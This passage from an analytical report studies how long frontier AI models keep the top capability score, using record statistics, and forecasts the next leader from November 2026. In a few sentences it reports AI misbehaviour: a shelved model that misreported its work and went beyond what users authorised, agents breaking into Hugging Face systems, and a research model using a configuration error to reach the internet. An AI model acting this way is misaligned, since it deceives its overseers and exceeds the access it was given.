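| Mid-November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 |
| Late November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 |

Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have led for a single day because the new version of the Artificial Analysis index was only a day old. The model was already available when that version was introduced.

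ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026) reproduces Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemini 4 Carbon, dated 28 October, and Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) reported the launch that day. At first, only selected security specialists could use the model. Google opened it to paying subscribers, developers and businesses on 10 November, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026).

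For a list of records, 28 October is the better date, because Google had announced the model, outsiders were using it, and its index score was public by the next day. A list of models that ordinary customers can use should start Carbon's lead on 10 November. PYMNTS reported Fable 5.2 in first place by about mid-November, so Carbon led for two to three weeks counting from 28 October, or about a week counting from 10 November.

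Carbon's one-point lead is also too small to be convincing. Carbon came first on four of the nine tests (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026), so different weights could easily have changed the order. In July, Artificial Analysis described Claude Opus 5 at 61 and Claude Fable 5 at 60 as "effectively tied". By that standard, Carbon only tied with Opus 5.5, and the first clear change of lead after version 5 appeared came with Fable 5.2.

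Even Fable 5.2's lead depends on how much computation it uses for each answer. According to the blog thezvi, it leads only at its highest setting, "max". One step lower, it scores 62, level with GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference can be much larger across the full range of settings. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. On a fixed budget, the leader could therefore be a different model, and the lead could have changed on different dates.

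A new version of this index can also make a newer model look worse than an older one. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 in July, but its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 49 on version 5, according to Tom's Hardware. The two scores come from different sets of tests, so they don't show that Fable 5.1 is weaker. A list that ignored the versions would also leave out Carbon, because its 59 is below the 61 that Claude Opus 5 scored in July. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with version 5 to track capabilities on one continuous scale.

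The two indexes tend to place the same models near the top but differ on which is first. In July, Artificial Analysis had Opus 5 a point ahead of Fable 5, which would end Fable 5's lead after 45 days. In the September ECI data, Fable 5 still led Opus 5 by 0.9 points. In late November, Artificial Analysis had Fable 5.2 three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, while thezvi reported that the two were level on the ECI.

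### Faster progress or smaller steps

Short leads could mean that progress has sped up, or that developers release new models more often and each one is a smaller improvement. The average length of a lead is the average improvement divided by the rate of progress. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, the best ECI score rose 36 points in 831 days, or about 16 points a year. The rise came in 16 steps of about 2.2 points, one every 52 days on average.

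Epoch AI's estimates show faster growth. One analysis finds that the rate rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports nearly the same rates but says it had not confirmed them on Epoch AI's page. At 8 points a year, equal-sized improvements would have come about every 103 days. Faster progress could therefore have halved the average time a model stayed in front, but GPT-4 led for almost seven times the average.

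The September analysis instead divides the models into reasoning models and all others. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best of the others improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The 6-point figure depends heavily on GPT-4. Epoch AI fitted a line to ten record-setting models, and GPT-4, the first of them, scored well above that line, which makes the slope shallower. A fit to the other nine gives about 11 points a year.

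Leaving GPT-4 out shows how much the apparent speed-up depends on a single model. The fit without GPT-4 isn't clearly better, though, because it covers only one year of models and ignores the slow progress at the top in 2023. GPT-4 affects this trend much as AlphaGo Zero affected the trend in training compute after 2017.

Other developers made progress while the top score stayed the same. Anthropic's best score rose from 121.1 with Claude Instant in August 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, a rate of almost 10 points a year, though both scores have wide error ranges. Much of GPT-4's long lead therefore seems to have come from its head start.

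More competition at the top is a weaker explanation than it seems. OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records after GPT-4, Anthropic three and Google two. Eight times, OpenAI overtook its own leading model, sometimes with a "Pro" version of a model it had released two months earlier. OpenAI's models led for 80% of the time between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5. If consecutive records by one company count as a single lead, OpenAI had three leads of about six or seven months, the longest from April to November 2025.

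No other company has taken the lead since 2023, though some have invested heavily. xAI's Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, scored 146.9 in July 2025, when o3-pro led with 147.5.

Rivals may still have pushed OpenAI to release models sooner. OpenAI regained the lead 16 days after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23 days after that of Gemini 3 Pro. Developers can't train a leading model from scratch in three weeks, but they can bring forward the release of one that is nearly ready. The dates are consistent with OpenAI having done this, but also with it having kept to its own schedule.

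GPT-4's lead lasted about seven times as long as the median later lead if any increase counts, and about four times as long with the two-point margin. This comparison only roughly measures the effect of small steps, but it indicates that they explain part of the difference. Faster progress and GPT-4's head start probably explain most of the rest. Those two causes are hard to separate because only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus took the lead before progress apparently sped up in April 2024, and Claude 3 Opus did so just weeks earlier.

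## How to tell whether a gap is longer than chance would give

GPT-4 led for 352 days and most later leaders for about seven weeks, but records come at uneven intervals even when the pace of research is constant. To judge whether a gap needs a special explanation, we need to know how long gaps would be without one. We can calculate this with a reference model, which is a simple assumption about how results arise. The models below assume, in turn, no progress, steady growth with some noise, and a single system far above the trend.

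### Records without a trend

If successive systems differ only by luck, each result is an independent draw from the same distribution. The nth system then sets a record with probability 1/n, because each of the n results so far is equally likely to be the largest. This holds for any distribution in which ties are impossible.

A record set by the nth system therefore still stands after the Nth with probability n/N. A record set by the 10th system has an even chance of surviving the 20th and a one-in-ten chance of surviving the 100th. If a field publishes ten systems a year, that record has an even chance of lasting a year, while one set by the 100th system has an even chance of lasting ten years. Gaps lengthen simply because there are more results to beat. *Records in a changing world* derives another consequence, that the expected wait for the next record is infinite. The chance of a very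 long wait shrinks so slowly that rare long waits dominate the average.

The 1/n rule is a useful baseline because it doesn't require knowing the distribution. *Record-breaking temperatures reveal a warming climate* (Wergen and Krug, 2010) applies it to European weather stations. In a stable climate, each calendar day has a 1/30 chance of setting a record high in the 30th year of measurements, so a station should see about 12 record days that year. The stations averaged 17 in 2005, and Wergen and Krug attribute the extra five to warming.

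The same test works for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The July edition covered 168 models, so without a trend the expected number of records would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/168, or about 5.7, with a standard deviation of about 2. Epoch AI counted 18: GPT-4 and the 17 leaders after it. Luck alone would almost never produce so many. Faster releases can't explain the excess, because the expected number depends on how many models there are and not on the time between them.

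Faster releases matter when we measure gaps in months. In 1975, the statistician Mark Yang considered a population of athletes that grows by a factor of *a* between competitions, with no change in ability. The chance that a competition produces a record then settles at (*a* − 1)/*a*. If the number of AI systems published doubled every year, each year would have a 50% chance of a new record, and gaps would average two years no matter how long the list became. A steady flow of records is therefore weak evidence that the typical system is improving.

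Yang put the growth between Olympic Games at about 8%. That gives each event only a 7% chance of a record per Games, which is too low to explain how often Olympic records fell. But the number of attempts is often hard to find. Wergen (2012) notes in *Records in stochastic processes* that athletics lists usually keep only the best performances. AI has the same problem, since laboratories don't publish most of their training runs.

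### Steady growth plus noise

Yang's result led two other statisticians, Ballerini and Resnick, to study a population that improves. In their model, result number n is

Xₙ = cn + Yₙ

where c is the growth per entry and Yₙ is random noise from a fixed distribution. They proved that the chance of a record no longer falls towards zero but settles at a constant level, provided the noise has a finite average.

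When the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail, the chance of a record levels off at 1 − e^(−c/b), where b measures the width of the noise and the standard deviation is about 1.28b. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010) note in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* that records are also independent of each other in this case. A record therefore survives the next m entries with probability e^(−mc/b).

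We apply this to the natural logarithm of training compute. Suppose developers publish one large system a month and compute grows 4.2-fold a year, so c = ln 4.2 / 12 ≈ 0.12. If b = 1, systems typically lie within a factor of 3.6 of the trend, and each has an 11% chance of setting a record. Records then come about nine months apart on average.

| Noise | Typical distance from the trend | Average gap | Chance a record lasts 31 months | Chance it lasts 46 months |
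|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | Factor of 3.6 | 9 months | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| b = 2 | Factor of 13 | 17 months | 16% | 6% |

The last two columns use the shorter and longer estimates of how long AlphaGo Zero's compute record stood. Doubling b at the same growth rate makes the longer gap about sixteen times as likely. We therefore can't judge whether a gap is unusual from the growth rate alone. We also need to know how widely systems scatter around the trend, and a sample of only the largest systems understates that scatter.

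The rate becomes constant only after the trend has risen by about as much as the noise. Wergen and Krug's estimates imply that this takes about 70 years for European temperatures, because warming is slow compared with year-to-year variation. In the compute example with b = 1, it takes less than a year. The 1/n rule is therefore a reasonable baseline for temperature records but a poor one for training compute.

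With other kinds of noise, one record can change the chance of another soon afterwards. Franke and colleagues found in simulations that records "seem to repel each other" for several distributions. Wergen reports later work in which a second record tends to be less likely straight after the first when extreme values are rarer than under an exponential distribution, and becomes more likely when they are more common.

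A downward trend in results can make a record last forever. *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (2011) shows that the chance of a new record then falls faster than it would without a trend. According to Wergen, athletes broke almost no records in the throwing events after urine tests could detect anabolic drugs, because they competed under harder conditions than the record holders had. An AI contest that tightened its limits on hardware could produce a long gap between records in the same way.

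Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a related model for the costs of 53 technologies. They treated progress as a random walk with drift, in which each period's cost equals the last one plus an average change and a random shock. They forecast past costs from earlier data to check how large the errors of such forecasts should be. In both models, the rate of new records settles to a constant as long as growth is steady. *Record statistics for biased random walks, with an application to financial data* (2011) derives this for the random walk.

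After a large jump in a random walk, later results start from the new level, so the next record need not take longer than usual. In Ballerini and Resnick's model, later results fall back to the trend, so a large jump delays the next record. AlphaGo Zero fits their model better, since most of the large systems that followed used less compute. A new training method may be closer to a random walk, because other developers can copy it.

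A random walk also produces many records without any steady growth. Wergen's formula gives an average of about 15 records for a random walk of 168 entries, so the capabilities index's 18 records would be unremarkable if it were a random walk. But the index hardly resembles one from one model to the next. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150 points, it also released the small model GPT-5 nano, which scored 141.

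### A constant rate of new leaders

If records arrive independently at a constant rate of λ a month, the chance that a gap lasts longer than t months is e^(−λt). The index had 17 changes of lead in the 28 months from the end of February 2024 to the end of June 2026, or about 0.61 a month. At that rate, the chance that a gap lasts more than three months is e^(−0.61 × 3) ≈ 16%, and the chance that it lasts more than six months is about 3%.

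These percentages are imprecise. Seventeen events are compatible with a true average of about 10 to 27 in the same period, which puts the chance of a six-month gap between 0.3% and 12%. The definition of a new leader affects the percentages as much, as the next table shows.

| Basis | Changes a month | Gap over 3 months | Gap over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase | 0.61 | 16% | 3% |
| Any increase, at half that rate | 0.30 | 40% | 16% |
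| At least two points, including the open lead | 0.29 | 42% | 18% |

The rate may also change over time. At 0.61 changes a month, a lead as long as GPT-4's 352 days would have a chance of about 1 in 1,100. But by one of Epoch AI's estimates, capabilities grew about half as fast before April 2024 as afterwards. If changes of lead were also half as frequent, the chance rises to 3%. GPT-4's long lead is therefore good evidence that the later rate didn't apply in 2023, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 was exceptional for its time.

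Clustered releases also weaken the calculation. OpenAI twice regained the lead about three weeks after Google had taken it, and if it timed those releases in response to Google's, the changes were not independent. In the extreme case where all the changes came in such linked pairs, there would be half as many independent events, and the chance of a six-month gap would rise from 3% to roughly 16%.

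The leads since GPT-4 have been more regular than they would be if records came independently at a constant rate. In that case, the average length and the standard deviation would be about equal, but in the September data the 16 finished leads average 52 days with a standard deviation of 25. Some of the regularity comes from listing only one leader per day, which removes the very shortest leads. The rest may reflect developers' release schedules. If those schedules continue, the probability of a six-month gap is even lower than the formula gives.

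### After one very large system

When a system lands far above the trend, the trend needs time to catch up. Suppose the previous record was on the trend and the new one is k times as high. If the trend grows by a factor g each year, it reaches the new record when gᵗ = k, that is, after

t = ln k / ln g years

counted from the date of the previous record. The result is only the time at which systems on the trend reach the old record, so it ignores the scatter around the trend.

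For AlphaGo Zero, the previous record should be GNMT, from September 2016, the last record before the AlphaGo programs, because AlphaGo Master was already far above the trend. By the 2022 dataset's figures, AlphaGo Zero used about 44 times as much compute as GNMT, so k is 44. At 4.2-fold growth a year, the trend takes ln 44 / ln 4.2 ≈ 2.6 years to rise from GNMT's compute to AlphaGo Zero's. It reaches that level in May 2019, 19 months after AlphaGo Zero's announcement.

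The record fell in May 2020 according to Lyzhov's comparison, and in August 2021 according to the 2022 dataset. The table shows how much of the gap remains for each date under several growth rates from Epoch AI.

| Growth a year | Where the rate comes from | Trend catches up | Left if the record fell in May 2020 | Left if it fell in August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | Top 10 since 2018, with the AlphaGo systems | November 2019 | 6 months | 21 months |
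| 4.2-fold | Top 10 since 2018, without them | May 2019 | 12 months | 27 months |
| 5.3-fold | Top 10, 2010 to May 2024 | January 2019 | 16 months | 31 months |
| 6.9-fold | Top 10, 2010 to June 2020 | September 2018 | 20 months | 35 months |

The 3.3-fold rate is a poor choice because AlphaGo Zero's own high value helps lower it. Even the 4.2-fold rate comes from years in which growth at the frontier had already slowed, so using it treats the slowdown as part of the normal trend and tests only whether the gap was longer than that trend would give. With OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, the trend would have been expected to catch up with AlphaGo Zero in April 2018, a month before OpenAI described that doubling.

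At 4.2-fold growth, the overshoot accounts for 19 months of the gap, about three-fifths of the shorter estimate and two-fifths of the longer one. The shorter estimate belongs with a lower figure for AlphaGo Zero's compute, which reduces k to about 32, moves the catch-up date to February 2019 and leaves 15 months of the gap after that date instead of 12.

Some further waiting is normal even after the trend has caught up. Compute records since 2013 have come about eight months apart on average. At that rate, the chance of waiting at least 12 more months is about 22%, at least 15 months about 15%, and at least 27 months only about 3%. The gap therefore needs little special explanation if the shorter estimate is right, but it still looks unusual if the longer one is.

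This conclusion depends on GNMT being on the trend, but GNMT was probably well above it. If GNMT was 4.2 times the trend value, the trend would have needed another year to catch up, until May 2020. GNMT would have to have been about 25 times the trend value to explain the whole delay to August 2021.

A fitted line is a better starting point than a single record. CSET's line gives about 35 petaflop/s-days, or 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, for October 2017. AlphaGo Zero was about 70 times above this by the lower compute figure and 100 times by the higher one. At the same 4.2-fold growth from that date, the line reaches the lower figure in September 2020, four months after the record fell. It reaches the higher figure in January 2021, seven months before the record fell by that figure.

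The agreement is encouraging but partly lucky, because the calculation combines the level of one trend with the growth rate of another. The calculation also tends to give dates that are too late, because some systems are always above a fitted line and one of them will usually break the record before the line reaches it. Counting from GNMT gives dates that are too early. Together, the two calculations suggest that AlphaGo Zero's height explains at least two-fifths of the gap and possibly nearly all of it.

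### Errors that make a gap look significant

Even a correct reference model can mislead if people apply it to a gap they picked because it was long. If each gap has a probability p of exceeding some length, the probability that at least one of n independent gaps exceeds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the rate of new leaders above, a single gap has a 3% chance of lasting over six months, but there is a 36% chance that at least one of 17 gaps will last that long. The longest of the 17 would last 5.7 months on average.

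AlphaGo Zero's record stood the longest of many. If we add the two AlphaGo programs to the list of compute records and remove the systems they would have kept off it, about 17 records remain between January 2013 and July 2025, with 16 gaps over 150 months. Suppose the first and last dates are fixed and the other 15 records fall at random between them. Then the chance that a particular gap takes up more than a share x of the period is (1 − x)¹⁵.

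| Estimate of AlphaGo Zero's gap | Chance for one particular gap | Chance that the longest of 16 is at least this long |
|---|---|---|
| 31 months | 3% | about 45% |
| 46 months | 0.4% | about 7% |

The right-hand column is the fair comparison because we chose to examine this gap for its length. Its values are 16 times those in the middle column, minus a small correction for cases in which two gaps are both that long. By this test, a 31-month gap is quite ordinary for such a list, and a 46-month gap is unusual but not extraordinary. The test assumes that records were equally likely throughout the period, which is doubtful because they came so close together in 2014.

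Leaving out an open gap has the opposite effect on the rest of the list, because it makes typical gaps look too short and any long gap stand out more. With the two-point margin, the eight finished leads after GPT-4 lasted 89 days on average. GPT-5.5 Pro had by then led for another 131 days without a successor. If records arrive at a constant rate, adding those days to the total and dividing by the eight changes gives an estimated average of 105 days. A gap would then have an 18% chance of lasting at least six months, compared with 13% if the open lead is left out.

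Another error is to judge how long gaps usually last from the current one. Longer gaps cover more days, so a random day is more likely to fall in one. The 17 finished leads between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 lasted 70 days on average. But a random day in that period fell in a lead that lasted 149 days on average, because GPT-4's lead alone covered 30% of the days.

If records arrive at random at a constant average rate, and somebody checks the list on a random day, the gap that day falls in will be twice as long, on average, as a typical gap. Comparing it with the average of all gaps would suggest a slowdown that hasn't happened, which may be one reason why progress so often seems to have stopped. People are also more likely to look into a record after it has stood for some time, which makes the bias worse.

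The hardest error to correct is choosing the measure after seeing the data. If ten unrelated measures each have a 5% chance of an unusually long gap, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have such a gap. That chance would be lower for measures of AI progress because they overlap, but each measure comes in several versions. On the capabilities index, for example, o1 led for 15 days by publication dates and 98 by release dates. An analyst who tries every margin, date and edition can usually find a version with an unusually long gap.

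Choosing a group of systems after seeing the data causes the same problem. Sevilla and colleagues chose their "large-scale" group this way, though they disclosed it and said they weren't confident in the distinction. A gap or slowdown within such a group is weaker evidence than one within a group whose rules were fixed beforehand, because the analyst saw the pattern before drawing the boundary.

The cleanest remedy is to fix the measure, margin and dating rule first, then test them on records nobody has seen yet. That isn't possible for AlphaGo Zero, because people study it for its long-standing record. The 7% in the table corrects for choosing the longest gap on a list of compute records, but not for choosing training compute over playing strength, test scores or any other measure. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of something unusual than even the 7% suggests.

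## What past gaps say about when the next frontier model will come

A forecast of the next frontier model also needs a measure, a margin and a dating rule fixed in advance. The dating rule needs the most care because a model's arrival could be dated in several ways, and the dates can be months apart.

### Four dates for one model

A developer finishes training a model, starts using it internally and usually releases it to the public later. Outside testers may confirm a record before the release, after it or never. For most models, only some of these dates are public.

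| Model (2026) | Training finished | In use at the developer | Public release | Record confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | Unknown | 9 June | About 16 June (ECI) |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably by 28 September | By 28 September | Never | Never |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June or later | Before 9 November | 9 November | Mid-November (Artificial Analysis) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | After 18 May | Unknown | 17 November | By 26 November (GDPx, a test of expert work) |

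The training dates for the last two models come from their knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training text ends. TecAdmin (2026) lists a cutoff of 18 May for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI can't have finished training the model before then, so it must have finished in the six months before release.

Internal use is just as hard to date. In a test, about 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). The article doesn't give a date for Anthropic's run of the earlier model.

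Test results don't always come out when a model does. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But METR may not publish its time horizons until some time after a release. ProPakistani reported Fable 5's record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) about a week after the model came out. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes that Mythos 5, a less restricted version of Fable 5, got no independent score because Anthropic didn't release it publicly.

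GPT-6.1 Astra shows that AI can become more capable during a gap between releases. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, but less honest about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised.

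OpenAI took 75 days to release a better model than GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September to 17 November, but it had a better model within 25 days. The 25-day figure is weaker evidence because it relies on the company's own account and GPT-6.1 Astra has no public score on any index.

### The argument from regularity

People often expect the next frontier model soon because recent gaps between such models were short. In doing so, they also assume that the causes of those short gaps are still present.

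The premise that past intervals were short is true on the ECI, where models that took the lead after GPT-4 kept it for a median of 48 days. The median rises to about 100 days with a two-point margin.

How long a lead lasts depends as much on the choice of test as on the margin. Fable 5.2 was still in front on the Artificial Analysis index in late November. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead by 19.3% to 16.4%, so Fable 5.2's lead on that test lasted eight days, measured by release dates. Kan and colleagues caution that safety filters lower both models' scores.

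It is much less certain whether the causes will persist. If the rate of progress on the ECI halved and each new leader still beat the last by the same margin, leads would last twice as long on average.

Progress may slow somewhat. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. Developers could expand this kind of training very quickly while it was a small part of the total. If it starts at 5% of the total, its share can grow at most twentyfold, and after that the computing spent on it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

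Commercial pressure works in the other direction. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 while preparing to go public, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*. Companies preparing to go public have a strong reason to show investors new products, even if each is only slightly better than the last.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because some intervals can be long even when the average is short. Four of the thirteen ECI leads that began between September 2024 and June 2026 lasted more than 60 days. The argument supports a range of dates with an early midpoint, though people often use it to support a single date.

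### Lulls that people read as slowdowns

The opposite mistake is to treat a quiet period as evidence that progress has stopped. In November 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, a Reuters report republished by IOL, described delays and disappointing results at the major laboratories. Three unnamed sources said researchers were struggling to build a large model that outperformed GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year, said the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.

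Five weeks later, OpenAI released o1, which raised the best ECI score by six points. The Reuters report had described o1's method and called it a possible way forward, so it was more careful than the headlines at the time that said scaling was dead.

The part about pre-training held up fairly well. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's next very large model, came out in February 2025 and scored five points below o1 in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model from October 2024. GPT-4.5 scored about three points higher than that model on the ECI, so OpenAI's disappointment was partly about which skills mattered to it.

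Later results contradicted the broader claim of a slowdown. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 13 points higher than the best model of nine months earlier. That is a faster rate than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the period since reasoning models appeared.

Yet GPT-5 seemed to support the idea that scaling was over. According to Transformer, each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, but it used less than GPT-4.5. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up about half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. Developers had also found cheaper ways to improve their models. Transformer concluded that large-scale pre-training had paused but not ended.

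GPT-5 also looked like a small step because OpenAI had already released most of the improvement. It scored 24 points more than GPT-4, but o3-pro, released in June 2025, had already gained 21 of those points. GPT-5 gained 2.5 points over o3-pro in 58 days, close to the usual rate. The best score rose 12.5 points over the next ten months, at about the same rate.

The observation that pre-training compute had stopped growing for a while was correct in this case. It is unclear whether growth has resumed, because developers rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, but no published figure confirms that it did.

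Sceptics may also have been right that test scores overstate practical progress. Naam compares the same models at an 80% success rate and finds that the time horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures for research tasks and 41 times as long as Google's.

A third lull came in August 2026. On 19 August, Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the frontier seemed "sort of paused". He considered several explanations, including a shortage of computing capacity and laboratories' fear of losing control of their models. Fifteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president called a "generational leap" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

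According to the September edition of the ECI, Claude Fable 5 had led for 71 days when Siegler wrote. That was a long wait but not an exceptional one, since two of the twelve leads that had started and ended since September 2024 were longer. The July edition put GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly ahead of Fable 5, which makes the wait 118 days, longer than any finished lead since GPT-4. Siegler was right that companies were holding models back, but the pause in releases was nearly over.

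### Whether pauses lengthen gaps

Shortly after GPT-4's release in March 2023, an open letter called on laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. GPT-4 held the top score on the ECI for 352 days, almost twice as long, but the gap between releases doesn't show whether the laboratories paused training.

But the letter called for a six-month pause in training. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google published in December 2023, used more than twice GPT-4's training compute. A training run that large and the testing after it take months, so some of Gemini's training probably fell within those six months. So a long gap between releases is poor evidence that anyone has paused training.

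The pauses of 2026 were short. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that the company also delayed GPT-6 Astra to strengthen its security. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

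In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A forecaster in mid-October could easily have assumed that training was still paused.

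OpenAI's releases provide a simple check on whether these pauses had any effect. The table lists OpenAI's leading general model at each step, excluding "Pro" versions.

| Model | Released | Days since the previous one | Pause in that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | None known |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | None known |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | None known |
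| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | None known |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | None known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | Two weeks in August |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 | 11 days in September; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |

The six intervals before the pauses averaged 56 days. The interval with the August pause was also 56 days, though it would presumably have been shorter without the delay to GPT-6 Astra. The next was 19 days longer than average, but two of the earlier six were longer than that. Nobody could tell from these dates alone that OpenAI had paused.

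Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had a clearer effect. If OpenAI had released it in October as planned, its customers would have had a better model 17 to 47 days earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting on its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A failed safety test just before release can therefore cause a longer delay than a two-week stop in training, because the developer has to wait for another model.

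The delay doesn't seem to have made OpenAI's next improvement smaller. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a gain of 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost.

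The gaps between Anthropic's releases have not lengthened. About twelve weeks passed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and fewer than ten between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Across the field, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon, became generally available between 9 and 18 November.

It may be too early to see the full effect, though. Models released in November were probably far along in training by September, so lost training time could instead delay the models of early 2027. Release dates also don't show when a company limits what a model can do. Anthropic deliberately kept some of Fable 5.2's AI research abilities at the level of an older model, Opus 5.5, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表* (2026). This could produce a long gap on a test of AI research while scores on other tests keep rising.

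### A forecast from 26 November 2026

This forecast defines the next frontier model as the next one to score higher on the ECI than every earlier model, by any margin. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were reportedly tied for the top score in late November, so the gap is measured from 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the earlier of the two.

Thirteen leads began between September 2024 and June 2026, all since reasoning models appeared. From shortest to longest, they lasted 16, 23, 28, 42, 47, 49, 55, 56, 58, 61, about 85 (Fable 5), 96 and 104 days. If GPT-6 Astra then led until 9 November, adding its 67 days would barely change the distribution.

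The current lead began on 9 November and had lasted 17 days by 26 November. It has already outlasted Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16-day lead, which leaves 12 past leads to compare it with. Their median is between 55 and 56 days, and a 55-day lead would end on 3 January 2027.

The 12 lengths also give a range for when the current lead will end. They leave 13 slots where a new length could fall: one below the shortest, 11 between the shortest and the longest, and one above the longest. If the current lead is typical, its length is equally likely to fall into any of these slots, so there is about an 85% chance (11 in 13) that the lead ends between 2 December and 21 February.

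This range should be somewhat wider, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could both be above the trend. One point seems a reasonable allowance, since past leads already include ordinary overshoots, such as o1's six-point jump, and Astra's similar score suggests that Fable 5.2 isn't far ahead of everyone else. At 14 points a year, each extra point takes about 26 days to make up.

A pause or a shelved model could add three weeks, as much extra time as OpenAI took in the autumn. A new government review could add a longer delay, since Siegler reports that in August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. Allowing for both delays moves the late end of the range from 21 February to 9 April.

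The next ECI record will therefore most likely come in late December or January, with about a 90% chance that it comes between 2 December and 9 April. The 90% is partly a judgement, because the allowances don't come from a fitted model. The same method gives quite different dates for other events, shown here before any widening.

| Event | Clock starts | Middle estimate | Range of past intervals |
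|---|---|---|---|
| New ECI record, any increase | 9 November | 3 January | 2 December to 21 February |
| New ECI record, two-point margin | 9 November | 16 February | 2 December to at least 20 March |
| OpenAI's next leading model | 17 November | 12 January | 15 December to 23 February |

The row with the two-point margin assumes that Fable 5.2 counts as a record under that rule. OpenAI's next leading model might not set a record, since GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5.

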